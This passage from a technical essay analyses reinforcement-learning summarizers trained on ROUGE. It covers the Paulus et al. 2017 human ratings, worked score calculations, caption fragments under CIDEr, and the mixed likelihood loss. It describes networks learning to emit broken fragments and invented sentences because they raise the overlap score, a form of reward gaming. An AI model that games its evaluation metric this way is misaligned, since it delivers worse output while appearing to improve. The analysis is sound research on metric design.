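Paulus and colleagues wanted to check whether the higher scores came with better summaries, and in particular whether the mixed model was more readable than the ROUGE-only one. For the first version of their paper, in May 2017, they drew 100 test articles at random from CNN/Daily Mail. For each article, a human evaluator saw the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, but not the article itself. The evaluator graded each summary for readability from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which.

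A revised version followed in November 2017 with a new evaluation, again on 100 articles. This time five people rated each summary with the article in front of them, and they also graded its relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

| Model | Readability, May | Readability, November | Relevance, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-only | 7.88 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-only | 5.43 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
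| Mixed | 8.15 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

In May the reference summaries averaged 9.85, so the evaluator had no trouble telling a journalist's sentences from a machine's.

All the grades were more than a point lower in November, perhaps because the raters were different people or because they could now compare each summary with its article, but the differences between models hardly changed. The ROUGE-only model was 2.45 points less readable than the likelihood-only model in May and 2.58 points less readable in November. The mixed model was ahead of the likelihood-only model by 0.27 points in May and 0.28 in November.

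The November raters also put the ROUGE-only model last on relevance, 0.82 points below the likelihood-only model, even though its ROUGE-1 was almost three points higher. This is in one way more surprising than the readability result, because ROUGE is meant to reward finding the right content. In their blog post, Paulus and colleagues credited ROUGE training with better coverage of the important information and likelihood training with the flow of the language. The bad writing may have lowered the relevance grade, much as Conroy and Dang suspected of the assessors in 2007, and a fragment such as "Lewis Hamilton has" conveys little content even if its words are relevant. The mixed model did gain on relevance, so the blog post's account may hold for ROUGE training that keeps the likelihood loss.

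Paulus and colleagues published no significance tests, no spread of the ratings and no measure of how well the raters agreed. For a rough estimate of the uncertainty, suppose individual grades are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 grades per model, as in May if one person graded each summary, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.28. A gap of 2.45 is then nearly nine standard errors, far beyond chance, while the mixed model's lead of 0.27 is about one. With 500 grades per model, as in November, the standard error falls to about 0.13, and the lead of 0.28 is a little over two standard errors.

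That second figure is probably too generous, because five grades of the same summary are not independent. But grading the summaries side by side removes some of the noise, and the mixed model did better both times. It is reasonable to believe that training on ROUGE alone made the summaries much less readable. The mixed model's summaries were likely more readable than those of the model trained only on likelihood, but this is not established, and the effect is small.

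Showing the summaries side by side may also have widened the gap, because a rater who sees an incoherent summary next to three coherent ones may mark it lower, and the others higher, than if each had appeared separately. This effect could hardly create a gap of two and a half points, though. The raters did not grade the first three sentences of the article, which are grammatical by construction and score about as well on ROUGE-2 as either of the models trained with ROUGE. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers would have preferred the mixed model to a system that only copies the opening.

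### The Jenson Button summaries

The paper's one full example is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the 2015 Bahrain Grand Prix because of a fault in his car. The four-sentence reference summary covers Button's missed start, his comments on Twitter during the race, Lewis Hamilton's run of results against his team-mate Nico Rosberg, and the news that Formula One would go to Azerbaijan.

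The ROUGE-only summary opens with two good sentences, copied almost word for word from the top of the article, but the rest is disjointed. The table splits the summary into pieces and gives the ROUGE-1 score for the summary up to the end of each piece. Scores are computed without stemming, and a hyphenated word counts as one word.

| Piece of the summary | Words found in the reference | ROUGE-1 so far |
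|---|---|---|
| "Button was denied his 100th race …" | 11 of 19 | 28.2 |
| "It capped a miserable weekend for the Briton." | 1 of 8 (the) | 27.9 |
| "Button has out-qualified." | 3 of 3 | 33.7 |
| "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." | 7 of 7 | 45.8 |
| "Lewis Hamilton has." | 2 of 3 (Lewis, Hamilton) | 48.5 |
| "In 11 races." | 1 of 3 (in) | 49.0 |
| "The race." | 1 of 2 (race) | 50.0 |
| "To lead 2,000 laps." | 0 of 4 | 48.1 |
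| "In." | 0 of 1 | 47.7 |
| "And." | 1 of 1 | 49.1 |

The second "in" does not count as a match because the reference contains the word only once. The original also has several full stops with no words before them. Paulus and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 50.00 for the summary, close to the 49.1 from this simpler count.

Nearly all the score beyond the first two sentences comes from three fragments, "Button has out-qualified", "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain" and "Lewis Hamilton has". Twelve of their thirteen words match the reference, raising ROUGE-1 from 27.9 to 48.5. Together they contain most of the reference's sentence about Hamilton, but in pieces and with the wrong man as the subject of "out-qualified". The last five fragments, eleven words in total, add only about half a point.

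It would be wrong to conclude that ROUGE prefers fragments to sentences here. The article itself contains a complete sentence about Hamilton that is almost identical to the one in the reference. If the model had copied that sentence after its first two and then stopped, its ROUGE-1 would have been 53.5, higher than the fragments got it. The fragments score far better than leaving Hamilton out, but not as well as writing about him properly. (The model could not know this when it wrote the summary, of course, since it sees the reference only in training.)

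The other two models score lower and read better, though their summaries also contain errors. The likelihood-only summary, which scores 41.58, also contains a fragment, "The Briton." It ends with the claim that Button had been in Azerbaijan for the first time since 2013, which does not appear in the article. The mixed summary, which scores 44.00, consists of four full sentences. One of them, "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", is also invented, and another begins "He quizzed after Nico Rosberg accused", a remnant of the article's way of introducing a tweet.

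The examples in the blog post have the same weakness. In an article about Kelly Osbourne's letter to her mother, a book of such letters had arrived just in time for Mother's Day, but in the model's summary Osbourne herself "has arrived just in time". In another summary, a billiard ball rolls down "a jumper" instead of a cue. The evaluator in May never saw the articles, and so could have noticed that such sentences were odd but not that they were false. Neither evaluation included a grade for accuracy.

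A single example can't show how often the ROUGE-only model failed this way. Paulus and colleagues describe short, truncated sentences towards the end of the summary as its most common readability problem, but they did not count them. The average readability of 4.18 in November suggests that the Button summary was not an outlier.

### Two models behind one abstract

Paulus and colleagues wrote that optimizing a single metric such as ROUGE with reinforcement learning can damage a model's output, and that ROUGE should not be the only objective for long summaries. But their abstract uses "our model" for two different models. It gives a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model", and the next sentence says that human evaluation "shows that our model produces higher quality summaries". The score belongs to the ROUGE-only model, which the human raters put last, while the higher human grades belong to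 the mixed model, whose ROUGE-1 was 39.87. Someone who reads only the abstract will wrongly believe that one model had both the best score and the best prose. The wording was still there when the paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2018.

The Salesforce group hardly concealed this, since the paper's tables list the models separately. They are even more open in the blog post, where they attribute the score of 39.87 to combined training and 41.16 to reinforcement learning alone. They call the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores "barely-readable" and recommend the model with combined training despite its lower score.

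The same post says that ROUGE generally correlates well with human judgment, which would make the ROUGE-only model an exception. Two years later, Paulus's lecture slides, *Abstractive Text Summarization with Deep Learning* (2019), described the correlation as weak, and weaker for abstractive systems than for extractive ones. The slides add that the 2017 model was still far less abstractive than human writers, because copying words from the article was the "safest" way to get a high ROUGE score.

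## Why the score rises while the sentences break

Paulus and colleagues reported that the ROUGE-only model wrote truncated sentences, but ran no experiment to find out why. Part of the explanation follows from the formula for $F_1$, and the rest has to come from measurements on other systems, some of which captioned images instead of summarizing news.

### When one more word raises the score

Suppose a candidate of $c$ words has $m$ matches with a reference of $r$ words. Precision is $m/c$, recall is $m/r$, and the formula for $F_1$ simplifies to

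$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Now add one word that has a probability $p$ of producing a new match. The candidate grows to $c+1$ words and the expected number of matches to $m+p$, so the expected score rises if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{c+r+1} > \frac{2m}{c+r}, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding a word to a summary raises its expected $F_1$ score whenever the word's chance of making a new match is more than half the current score. If the summary and the reference each have 50 words, with 20 matches, $F_1$ is 0.40 and the threshold is 20%. A word that matches raises the score by 1.6 points and one that doesn't lowers it by 0.4 points, so one match offsets four misses.

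*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the same threshold applies to a different problem, labeling documents with software. If the software's probabilities are accurate, it maximizes $F_1$ by attaching every label whose probability is at least half the best achievable score. Since $F_1$ can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%. The paper also proves that if the software can't distinguish which documents deserve a label, it maximizes $F_1$ by attaching the label to all of them.

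If every word in a summary had the same chance $p$ of matching the reference, the expected F1 score would be $2pc/(c+r)$, where $c$ is the length of the summary and $r$ is the length of the reference. This score rises with every added word. Extra length starts to lower the score only because the reference runs out of unmatched words.

Grammar isn't part of this calculation. It may affect the score indirectly, because the references are grammatical and a word that properly continues a sentence may be more likely to match, especially as part of a word pair. But stray function words also have a good chance of matching. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, broke down the ROUGE-1 matches of two abstractive systems on CNN/Daily Mail. Stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") supplied 48.4% of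 the matches, while verbs that matched together with their subject and object supplied 1.5%.

One of those systems, the 2017 copying network, scored 42.0 on stopwords alone, slightly above its overall score of 39.2. Roughly two in five of its stopwords must therefore have matched the reference summary, twice the threshold in the example. A stopword added at the end is less likely to match than the average one, because earlier stopwords have already used up many of the possible matches.

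### Why a fragment can beat a sentence

The network writes without seeing the reference, so training favours whatever scores best on average. Suppose the network could add a 12-word sentence to the 50-word summary from before. Four of the words, perhaps including a name and a verb, each have a 50% chance of adding a match, and the other eight each have a 10% chance. Adding the whole sentence gives 2.8 expected matches and raises the expected score from 40.0 to 40.7. Adding only the four likelier words gives 2 expected matches but raises the expected score to 42.3.

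This would explain why the broken sentences came mostly towards the end. The opening sentences of a news article tend to share many words with the reference, so copying them whole raises the score. Once the summary has used them, adding another whole sentence may no longer raise the score, though adding some of its words still can. In the Jenson Button summary, three of the last eleven words matched the reference, a rate of 27%, which is above the threshold of about 24%. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and nobody has measured the match rates of the ROUGE-only model's words.

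The reward in 2017 was ROUGE-L, which has the same formula with the length of the longest common subsequence in place of $m$. It also depends on word order, but in a summary of several sentences, only on the order within each candidate sentence. The standard software compares each reference sentence with each candidate sentence separately, then pools the reference words that matched in any comparison. Breaking a sentence up can therefore remove the penalty for bad order.

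In an invented example, the reference summary is "the storm closed the harbour for two days". The candidate "the harbour stayed closed for two days" scores 66.7 on ROUGE-L. Splitting it into "The harbour. Stayed closed. For two days." raises the score to 80.0, the same as its ROUGE-1, because "closed" now counts as a match and the software ignores full stops.

Paulus and colleagues do not say whether they computed the reward this way. Their CNN/Daily Mail scores fit the idea. ROUGE-L was 2.8 points below ROUGE-1 for the likelihood-only model and 3.0 below for the mixed model, but only 2.1 below for the ROUGE-only model. Chopping summaries into short pieces would narrow the gap, but so would better word order. On the *New York Times* data, however, the gap was about 3.9 points for all three models.

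### How much length alone is worth

Researchers adopted $F_1$ in place of recall partly because they expected it to penalize long summaries. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) tested this on CNN/Daily Mail by having four systems, one of which picked sentences from the article at random, produce summaries of many lengths. For all four, $F_1$ rose steeply with length at first and then slowly declined, and no system scored better above 100 words than below.

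The random sentences scored 24.5 on ROUGE-1 at an average of 43 words and 29.6 at 85 words, a gain of five points from length alone. With references of about 56 words, those scores imply about 12 matches in the shorter summaries and 21 in the longer ones. The 42 extra words therefore matched about 21% of the time, above the break-even threshold of 12% to 15%, which roughly accounts for the higher score.

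Sun and colleagues then examined 16 sets of summaries, from neural systems and simple baselines, which averaged between 43 and 85 words. In this range, longer summaries generally have an advantage. To correct for it, they divided each score by the score of random sentences at the same length, which reversed some rankings:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 | Ratio to random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
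| First three sentences | 85 | 40.1 | 1.35 |
| Copying network of 2017, final version | 62 | 39.2 | 1.40 |

The first three sentences of an article are a strong baseline partly because they are long. But a preference for length is only partly a defect of ROUGE. When Sun and colleagues asked people to rate the informativeness of openings from 1 to 7, the average rose from 4.13 at 38 words to 5.22 at about 93 words. Those openings consisted of complete sentences, so the extra words added information.

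The ROUGE-only model of 2017 was not among the 16 systems, and Paulus and colleagues published no average lengths, so it is unknown how much of the model's gain came from longer summaries. When they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, they noticed that the summaries almost always reached the maximum of 100 tokens, although the references averaged 53.

ROUGE-2's low threshold for adding words may have contributed. The likelihood-only model scored 14.81 on ROUGE-2, so an extra word pair needed only a 7.4% chance of matching to raise the expected score, whereas under ROUGE-L an extra word needed nearly 18%. This is weak evidence, though, because pairs also match less often than single words. Sun and colleagues found that the curves for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 had the same shape, which suggests that the lower threshold and the lower match rate largely cancel out. The abrupt endings may simply come from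 the 100-token limit, which cuts off any unfinished summary, as the word limit did for many of the systems in the 2007 evaluation.

### Fragments in image captions

The best measurements of this kind of damage come from image captioning. Rennie and colleagues mostly used self-critical training to maximize CIDEr, an overlap score for captions that counts sequences of up to four words and gives rare ones more weight. A captioning network ends each caption with a special marker. When Rennie and colleagues left this marker out of the CIDEr comparison, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains in the score. The problem disappeared when they counted the marker as a word, because a caption that stops after "with a" then contains the pair "a" plus end marker, which good references don't contain.

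They also found that the end marker must receive the reward, or captions run on. This may also explain the overlong ROUGE-2 summaries, since Paulus and colleagues do not describe how they treated the marker. Counting the marker as a word would not have helped with ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L, because it would match at the end of every summary, whether or not the last sentence was complete.

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, measured how much such fragments were worth. They trained a captioner on CIDEr with the self-critical method, and 46.4% of its captions ended in phrases like "with a" or "on a". Before this training, when the network had learned from likelihood alone, none did. Guo and colleagues then cut the fragments off and scored the captions again:

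| Captions | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 89.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Trained on CIDEr | 101.8 | 31.2 | 53.1 |
| Trained on CIDEr, fragments removed | 96.1 | 30.3 | 52.9 |

Almost half of the 12-point gain in CIDEr came from words that make the captions worse. This is direct evidence that training on an overlap score can teach a fluent network to write fragments because they raise the score. The fragments accounted for only 0.2 points of the 1.4-point gain in ROUGE-L, so the incentive may be weaker for a summarizer trained on ROUGE-L.

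Guo and colleagues also trained a captioner that could choose a word only if it completed a three- or four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the training captions. This removed all the bad endings. In 1,000 comparisons over 200 images, volunteers preferred the four-word version 400 times and the ordinary CIDEr-trained captioner 251 times, even though the four-word version had a lower CIDEr score (102.0 against 105.7).

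### One reward for the whole summary

The policy gradient may also harm readability because it gives every word in a sample the same weight. A stray "the" that lowers a 50-word sample's score by 0.4 points still becomes more probable if the whole sample beats the greedy output, and well-chosen words become less probable if their sample scores below it. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the task of working out which choices deserve the reward.

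Averaging over many samples should correct such errors, but a difference of 0.4 points is hard to detect. Suppose the other words make the score difference vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 5 points. It would then take about 600 samples of the same choice to estimate the stray word's effect with a standard error of 0.2 points. The choice of whether to stop after a complete sentence comes up constantly in training, but the choice of how to continue after "Lewis Hamilton has" comes up much less often, so its update depends mostly on luck.

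Imprecise credit assignment makes training noisy, but it doesn't favour fragments, because the noise affects good and bad words alike. With enough samples, training will eventually discourage fragments if they lower the expected score. If they raise it, better credit assignment will only help the network learn to write them sooner.

Researchers have tried giving each word its own credit in image captioning. Rennie and colleagues kept the sampled words up to a certain point, let the network complete the caption greedily, and used the score of the result as the baseline for the next word. This brought no significant gain. *Actor-Critic Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2017) reports that estimating a separate value for each word led to better training. Captions are much shorter than news summaries, so sharing one reward across all the words may do more harm in summarization. Rennie and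 colleagues expected their word-by-word baseline to matter more for other tasks.

Even perfect credit assignment would reward each word only for its contribution to the ROUGE score. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao et al., 2019) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between ROUGE and human ratings of individual CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

### Does ROUGE reward repetition?

Some later papers argue that training on ROUGE also causes repetition. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) wrote that exact matching "inevitably makes the generated sentences repetitive and incoherent". *A novel repetition normalized adversarial reward for headline generation* (2019) also attributes repetition to the ROUGE reward and points to repetitive headlines with high scores.

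Repetition usually doesn't raise the score under the standard ROUGE formula, because the formula caps the matches for each word and a second copy of a whole sentence adds almost none. In the 50-word example, repeating a 12-word sentence with no new matches lowers the score from 40.0 to 35.7. A repetitive headline can still score well if its other words match, but the repetition normally lowers its score. In the headline paper's experiment, a reward that included a repetition penalty reduced the repetition rate by 4.98% and raised ROUGE-1 by 3.24 points over the baseline.

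Summarizers also repeated themselves before anyone trained them on ROUGE. See and colleagues found that repetition was very common in the summaries of their copying network, which they had trained on likelihood alone. They fixed it with a mechanism called coverage. The network keeps a running total $k_i$ of the attention that each article word $i$ has received so far, and training adds a penalty at each step,

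$$\sum_i \min(a_i, k_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the attention on word $i$ at the current step. The penalty is large when the network returns to words it has already attended to. After 3,000 further training steps, about 1% of the total, the repetition had almost disappeared. ROUGE-1 rose by 3.1 points, ROUGE-2 by 1.6 and ROUGE-L by 3.0.

Other results agree, with one partial exception. *Summary Refinement through Denoising* (2019) reports that a second network, trained to clean up summaries, halved the repetition in a basic encoder-decoder's output and raised its ROUGE scores. The same method reduced repetition in the output of Chen and Bansal's summarizer from *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), but didn't improve its ROUGE scores.

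The evidence on the other side is a set of repetition rates from Li and colleagues. They trained summarizers on ROUGE-L, on BERTScore (which compares words by their vectors in a pretrained language model, so that near-synonyms count as close matches), and on combinations of these with each other or with likelihood. They did not use trigram blocking, because they wanted to see how repetitive the networks were without it. The table gives the share of single words that were repeats in Gigaword headlines, and of five-word sequences in CNN/Daily Mail summaries:

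| Training objective | Gigaword | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L and likelihood | 11.57% | 66.82% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L | 18.42% | 50.41% |
| BERTScore and likelihood | 20.15% | 25.98% |
| BERTScore alone | 7.20% | 22.03% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, both models with ROUGE in their objective repeated themselves far more than the other two. But on Gigaword, the model trained on ROUGE and likelihood repeated fewer words than the one trained on BERTScore and likelihood. Li and colleagues give no rate for a likelihood-only model, so we can't tell whether ROUGE training caused the repetition on CNN/Daily Mail or just failed to remove what was already there. ROUGE could also encourage repetition indirectly, by barely penalizing a network for continuing to write when it has nothing new to add.

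The scoring software may also be partly responsible. One of Li and colleagues' examples includes a headline ending in "vote yes to euro" and a copy ending in "euro euro". By the standard formula, the extra word should lower ROUGE-L from 90.0 to 85.7, but they list both headlines at 93.47. A third version, with the unmatched word "adopting", gets 88.89. Apparently their software penalized an unmatched new word but not a repeated one. If they used the same software for the reward, the ROUGE part of the reward did not discourage repetition.

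The 2017 human ratings can't settle the question, because Paulus and colleagues applied trigram blocking to every model's output. They had noticed that reference summaries almost never contain the same three-word sequence twice, so they set the probability of any word that would complete a repeated sequence to zero. They did this only when generating the final summaries, so the ROUGE-only network could have become repetitive in training without the raters seeing much of it.

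Blocking repeated phrases may have caused some of the fragments. When the network is about to repeat a phrase, blocking forces it to switch to another word partway through, and it wasn't trained to continue from there. But the likelihood-only model produced far more readable summaries with the same blocking, so blocking alone can't explain the broken sentences.

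## The mixed objective: adding likelihood training back

To fix the broken sentences, Paulus and colleagues kept training the network to predict the reference summary while also rewarding it for ROUGE. Several other groups soon copied this mixed objective, often with the same weight of 0.9984.

### The loss and the reason for it

For each article, the training software computes two losses and adds them:

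$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\,L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{ml}}$$

$L_{\text{rl}}$ is the self-critical loss on a summary the network sampled, and $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the likelihood loss on the reference. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ROUGE-only model, and setting it to 0 gives the likelihood-only model. Unlike in MIXER, the likelihood loss stays until training ends.

Paulus and colleagues reasoned that a system can raise its ROUGE score without becoming more readable, because ROUGE only measures overlap. They thought a language model captures readability better. The likelihood loss trains a language model conditioned on the article, so they expected it to steer the network towards natural sentences. They also pointed out that Wu and colleagues had used a similar mixture on shorter texts in their 2016 translation system. That precedent was not encouraging, because Chaganty and colleagues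 cite the same system for its worse human ratings.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, later checked the idea against the human ratings from the 2017 experiment. They scored the rated summaries with BERT, a pretrained language model, and compared the rankings. The BERT score had a correlation of 0.21 with readability, while the three ROUGE scores had correlations of 0.12 to 0.14. ROUGE correlated better with relevance, at 0.18 compared with 0.08 for BERT. Paulus and colleagues would have predicted this pattern, but all the correlations are weak. With 300 summaries, each has a sampling error of roughly 0.06, so BERT's lead on readability could be due to chance.

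### What a weight of 0.9984 means

With $\gamma = 0.9984$, the likelihood loss has a weight of 0.0016, which is 1/624 of the weight on the ROUGE loss. The two losses have different sizes, and Paulus and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a scaling factor that accounts for this, so the weights alone don't show how much each loss influences training. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for their values near 1.

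Both losses are sums of log probabilities, with one term per word. In the likelihood loss, each reference word counts fully. The reinforcement loss multiplies each sampled word's term by the difference in reward between the sample and the greedy output, which is usually a small fraction. After weighting, the two kinds of word count as follows:

$$\text{reference word: } 1-\gamma = 0.0016 \qquad\qquad \text{sampled word: } \gamma\,\big|r(y^s)-r(\hat y)\big|$$

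If ROUGE runs from 0 to 1, the two are equal when the rewards differ by 0.0016, or 0.16 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the sample beats the greedy output by 0.05, each of its words has a weight of about 0.05, which outweighs likelihood by 31 to 1. If the two outputs tie, the likelihood loss is the only one that changes the network. (Paulus and colleagues don't state the scale of their reward. On a scale of 0 to 100, the same difference would outweigh likelihood by about 3,100 to 1.)

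Even when outweighed 31 to 1, the likelihood loss can matter because it consistently favours the choices made in the references. The reinforcement loss may make a given choice more likely after one sample and less likely after the next, depending on how the rest of the summary scored. Shi and colleagues note that gradients estimated from one sample vary widely.

Random pushes partly cancel, so their total over $N$ updates typically grows with $\sqrt{N}$, while the total of a steady pull grows with $N$. With pushes 31 times as strong as the pull, the totals are equal after about $31^2$, or roughly 1,000, updates to the same choice. After 10,000 updates, the pull's total is about three times that of the random pushes. One pass through CNN/Daily Mail covers 287,113 articles, so common choices, such as whether to finish a sentence before stopping, come up often enough for the pull to outweigh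 the noise.

Cancelling noise is not the whole story, because a fragment may raise ROUGE on average, and that part of the reward does not cancel. Suppose that at some point in a summary the network writes a fragment with probability $p$ and otherwise continues properly. The fragment earns $d$ more ROUGE on average, and the references always continue properly. On average, an update then changes the fragment's raw score in proportion to

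$$\gamma\,p(1-p)\,d \;-\; (1-\gamma)\,p$$

which is positive only if

$$(1-p)\,d > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \approx 0.0016$$

Under ROUGE alone, $\gamma$ is 1 and any advantage, however small, makes the fragment more common. Under the mixed loss, a rare fragment stays rare unless it raises ROUGE by more than 0.16 points. If it raises ROUGE by 0.32 points, its probability settles at 50%, and if by 1.6 points, at 90%. So this much likelihood training should stop only the fragments that gain very little.

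The Jenson Button summaries fit this account. The last five scraps in the ROUGE-only summary each added only about 0.1 points of ROUGE-1, and the mixed summary has none. But this is a single example, and the reward was ROUGE-L, not ROUGE-1.

Later work on language models often uses a different safeguard, a penalty that lowers the reward when the network writes text that is much less probable under the starting model than under the network itself. This penalty applies to the network's own output and needs no reference summary. The likelihood loss trains only on the reference, so it never directly penalizes a fragment the network has written.

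### The evidence from 2017

On CNN/Daily Mail, the mixed model kept a little over half of the ROUGE-only model's gain in ROUGE-1 (1.57 of 2.86 points) and about two fifths of its gain in ROUGE-L (1.41 of 3.59). The November raters scored it 2.86 points higher for readability than the ROUGE-only model. Paulus and colleagues concluded that mixing the losses had solved the readability problem. The evidence supports this for their own system, though the mixed model scored only slightly higher for readability than the likelihood-only model.

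They also report results for only one value of $\gamma$ and don't explain how they chose it. Their experiment can't show whether slightly more likelihood training would have made the summaries even more readable, or whether slightly less would have kept more of the ROUGE gain.

A readable summary can still be false. The mixed model produced the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", apparently from a sentence in the article saying that Nico Rosberg had beaten his Mercedes team-mate, Lewis Hamilton, only once in the 11 races since the two collided in Belgium. The model's sentence is grammatical, but it has the wrong driver and the wrong place.

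The false sentence also raised the score. Five of its eleven words match the reference ("Button", "team", "mate", "in" and "races"), if the count strips word endings, splits hyphenated words and treats each full name as one code, as in the anonymized dataset. Counted this way, the whole summary scores 44.0, the figure Paulus and colleagues report. Without the false sentence it would score 40.4. The likelihood loss offers little protection against such errors, because it rewards the network for predicting the reference's words and does not compare generated sentences with the article.

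### Deep communicating agents

*Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization* (Celikyilmaz, Bosselut and colleagues, 2018) made the most elaborate early use of the mixed loss. To improve summaries of long articles, its model divides each article among several encoders, called agents. Each agent encodes its own part, sends the others a vector that summarizes it, and then updates its encoding using the average of the vectors it receives. The decoder weights its attention to each agent anew at every word.

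They also changed the reward. Instead of giving the whole summary one score, they rewarded each sentence for the amount it added:

$$r(o_q) = r\big([o_1,\dots,o_q]\big) - r\big([o_1,\dots,o_{q-1}]\big)$$

where $o_q$ is the $q$-th sentence. If a summary scores 0.20 after one sentence, 0.32 after two and 0.31 after three, the sentences earn 0.20, 0.12 and −0.01. A weak third sentence no longer benefits from two good ones before it, which eases the credit assignment problem. But a fragment that raises the score still earns a positive reward. A further loss discouraged repetition by penalizing the network when its internal states at the ends of two consecutive sentences were too similar.

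The table compares their models with and without ROUGE training (each cell gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L). The three-agent models also use the repetition loss.

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder, likelihood | 36.12 / 14.38 / 33.83 | 44.28 / 26.01 / 37.87 |
| One encoder, mixed | 38.01 / 16.43 / 35.49 | 46.15 / 29.50 / 39.38 |
| Three agents, likelihood | 41.11 / 18.21 / 36.03 | 47.30 / 30.50 / 41.06 |
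| Three agents, mixed | 41.69 / 19.47 / 37.92 | 48.08 / 31.19 / 42.33 |

Adding ROUGE training raised every score. On CNN/Daily Mail, it added 1.9 points of ROUGE-1 with one encoder but only 0.6 with three agents. Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the other changes to the system. ROUGE-2 rose more than ROUGE-1 on this dataset, unlike in the ROUGE-only model of 2017, so these networks did not match more single words at the expense of word pairs. The final model also scored higher than the first three sentences of the article on all three measures.

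Celikyilmaz and colleagues compared the three-agent system with a single-encoder system by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5, with five workers per summary. The three-agent summaries had significantly higher average ratings for focus (3.88 against 3.69) and overall quality (3.68 against 3.56). The difference in coherence (3.75 against 3.69) was not statistically significant. When workers instead chose between two summaries without seeing the article or the reference, they preferred the three-agent summary for coherence 173 times and the single-encoder summary 89 times, with 38 ties.

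We can learn little about the mixed loss from these ratings, because the raters saw no summaries from a likelihood-only or ROUGE-only version. Both systems they rated had apparently trained on ROUGE and likelihood together, since the paper's sample summaries identify the single-encoder system as the mixed one in the second row.

### The weights other groups used

Celikyilmaz and colleagues tried $\gamma$ at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 and settled on 0.97, which gave the best gains for almost all their multi-agent models. They don't publish the scores for the other two values. Li and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ to 0.998 for Gigaword headlines and took 0.9984 from the 2017 paper for CNN/Daily Mail. The table shows what these numbers imply if each loss is a sum over words and ROUGE runs from 0 to 1:

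| Source | $\gamma$ | ROUGE difference at which the weights are equal | ROUGE against likelihood at a difference of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | 0.9984 | 0.16 points | 31 to 1 |
| Li and colleagues, Gigaword | 0.998 | 0.20 points | 25 to 1 |
| Celikyilmaz and colleagues | 0.97 | 3.1 points | 1.6 to 1 |

A value of 0.97 gives likelihood about 19 times as much relative weight as 0.9984 does. In practice the gap may be larger, because the reward for one sentence tends to be smaller than the reward for a whole summary.

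Such comparisons are rough because research groups define their losses differently. *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (2018) averages the reinforcement loss over the words of the sample instead of summing it, so that loss is many times smaller at the same $\gamma$. The paper adopts the mixture because of the 2017 result and tunes the weight on validation data.

Other groups didn't tune the likelihood weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization* (2022) still uses 0.0016, although its pretrained network is quite unlike the one from 2017. It uses the same value for WikiHow, a dataset that Paulus and colleagues never tried.

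Adding likelihood training also did not stop the ROUGE reward from discouraging new wording. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018), Paulus, Xiong and Socher, with Wojciech Kryściński, added a separate language model to the decoder. This led to more words and word pairs that did not occur in the article under likelihood training, but not under mixed training with ROUGE as the reward.

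### A mixed model with unreadable summaries

The strongest evidence against the mixed loss as a remedy comes from Scialom and colleagues, who report using it for all their reinforcement-trained models. They started with a copying network trained on likelihood, then trained it further with ROUGE-L as the reward. This raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62 and ROUGE-L from 37.44 to 41.60, but lowered ROUGE-2 from 17.78 to 16.30. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles, and readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, a larger drop than the ROUGE-only model's in 2017. The summaries often began reasonably and then turned into meaningless text.

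So a likelihood term does not guarantee readable summaries, though it is less clear why it failed here. Scialom and colleagues give no value of $\gamma$ for this model, but they say they followed Paulus and colleagues in their choice of reward and tried both 0.5 and 0.9984 with other rewards. If they used 0.9984 here, the weight that worked for Paulus and colleagues' network failed for theirs. The two systems also differed in architecture, and judging by the final scores, this one had probably been optimized further for ROUGE.

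For two models with rewards based partly on question answering, Scialom and colleagues reported results with $\gamma = 0.5$, which had worked better than 0.9984. These models scored 5.94 and 6.96 for readability. In their formula, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9984 to 0.5 makes the relative weight of the likelihood loss 624 times as large, but they mistakenly took the lower value as a sign that a better reward removes the need for likelihood training. The new rewards may well have helped, but so may the extra likelihood training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

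### A sweep over the weights

Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, did publish scores for a range of weights. They trained PEGASUS, a large pretrained summarization network, on nine datasets, combining the likelihood loss with basic REINFORCE and giving likelihood a weight between 0.1 and 0.9. These are the ROUGE-1 scores on CNN/Daily Mail validation articles:

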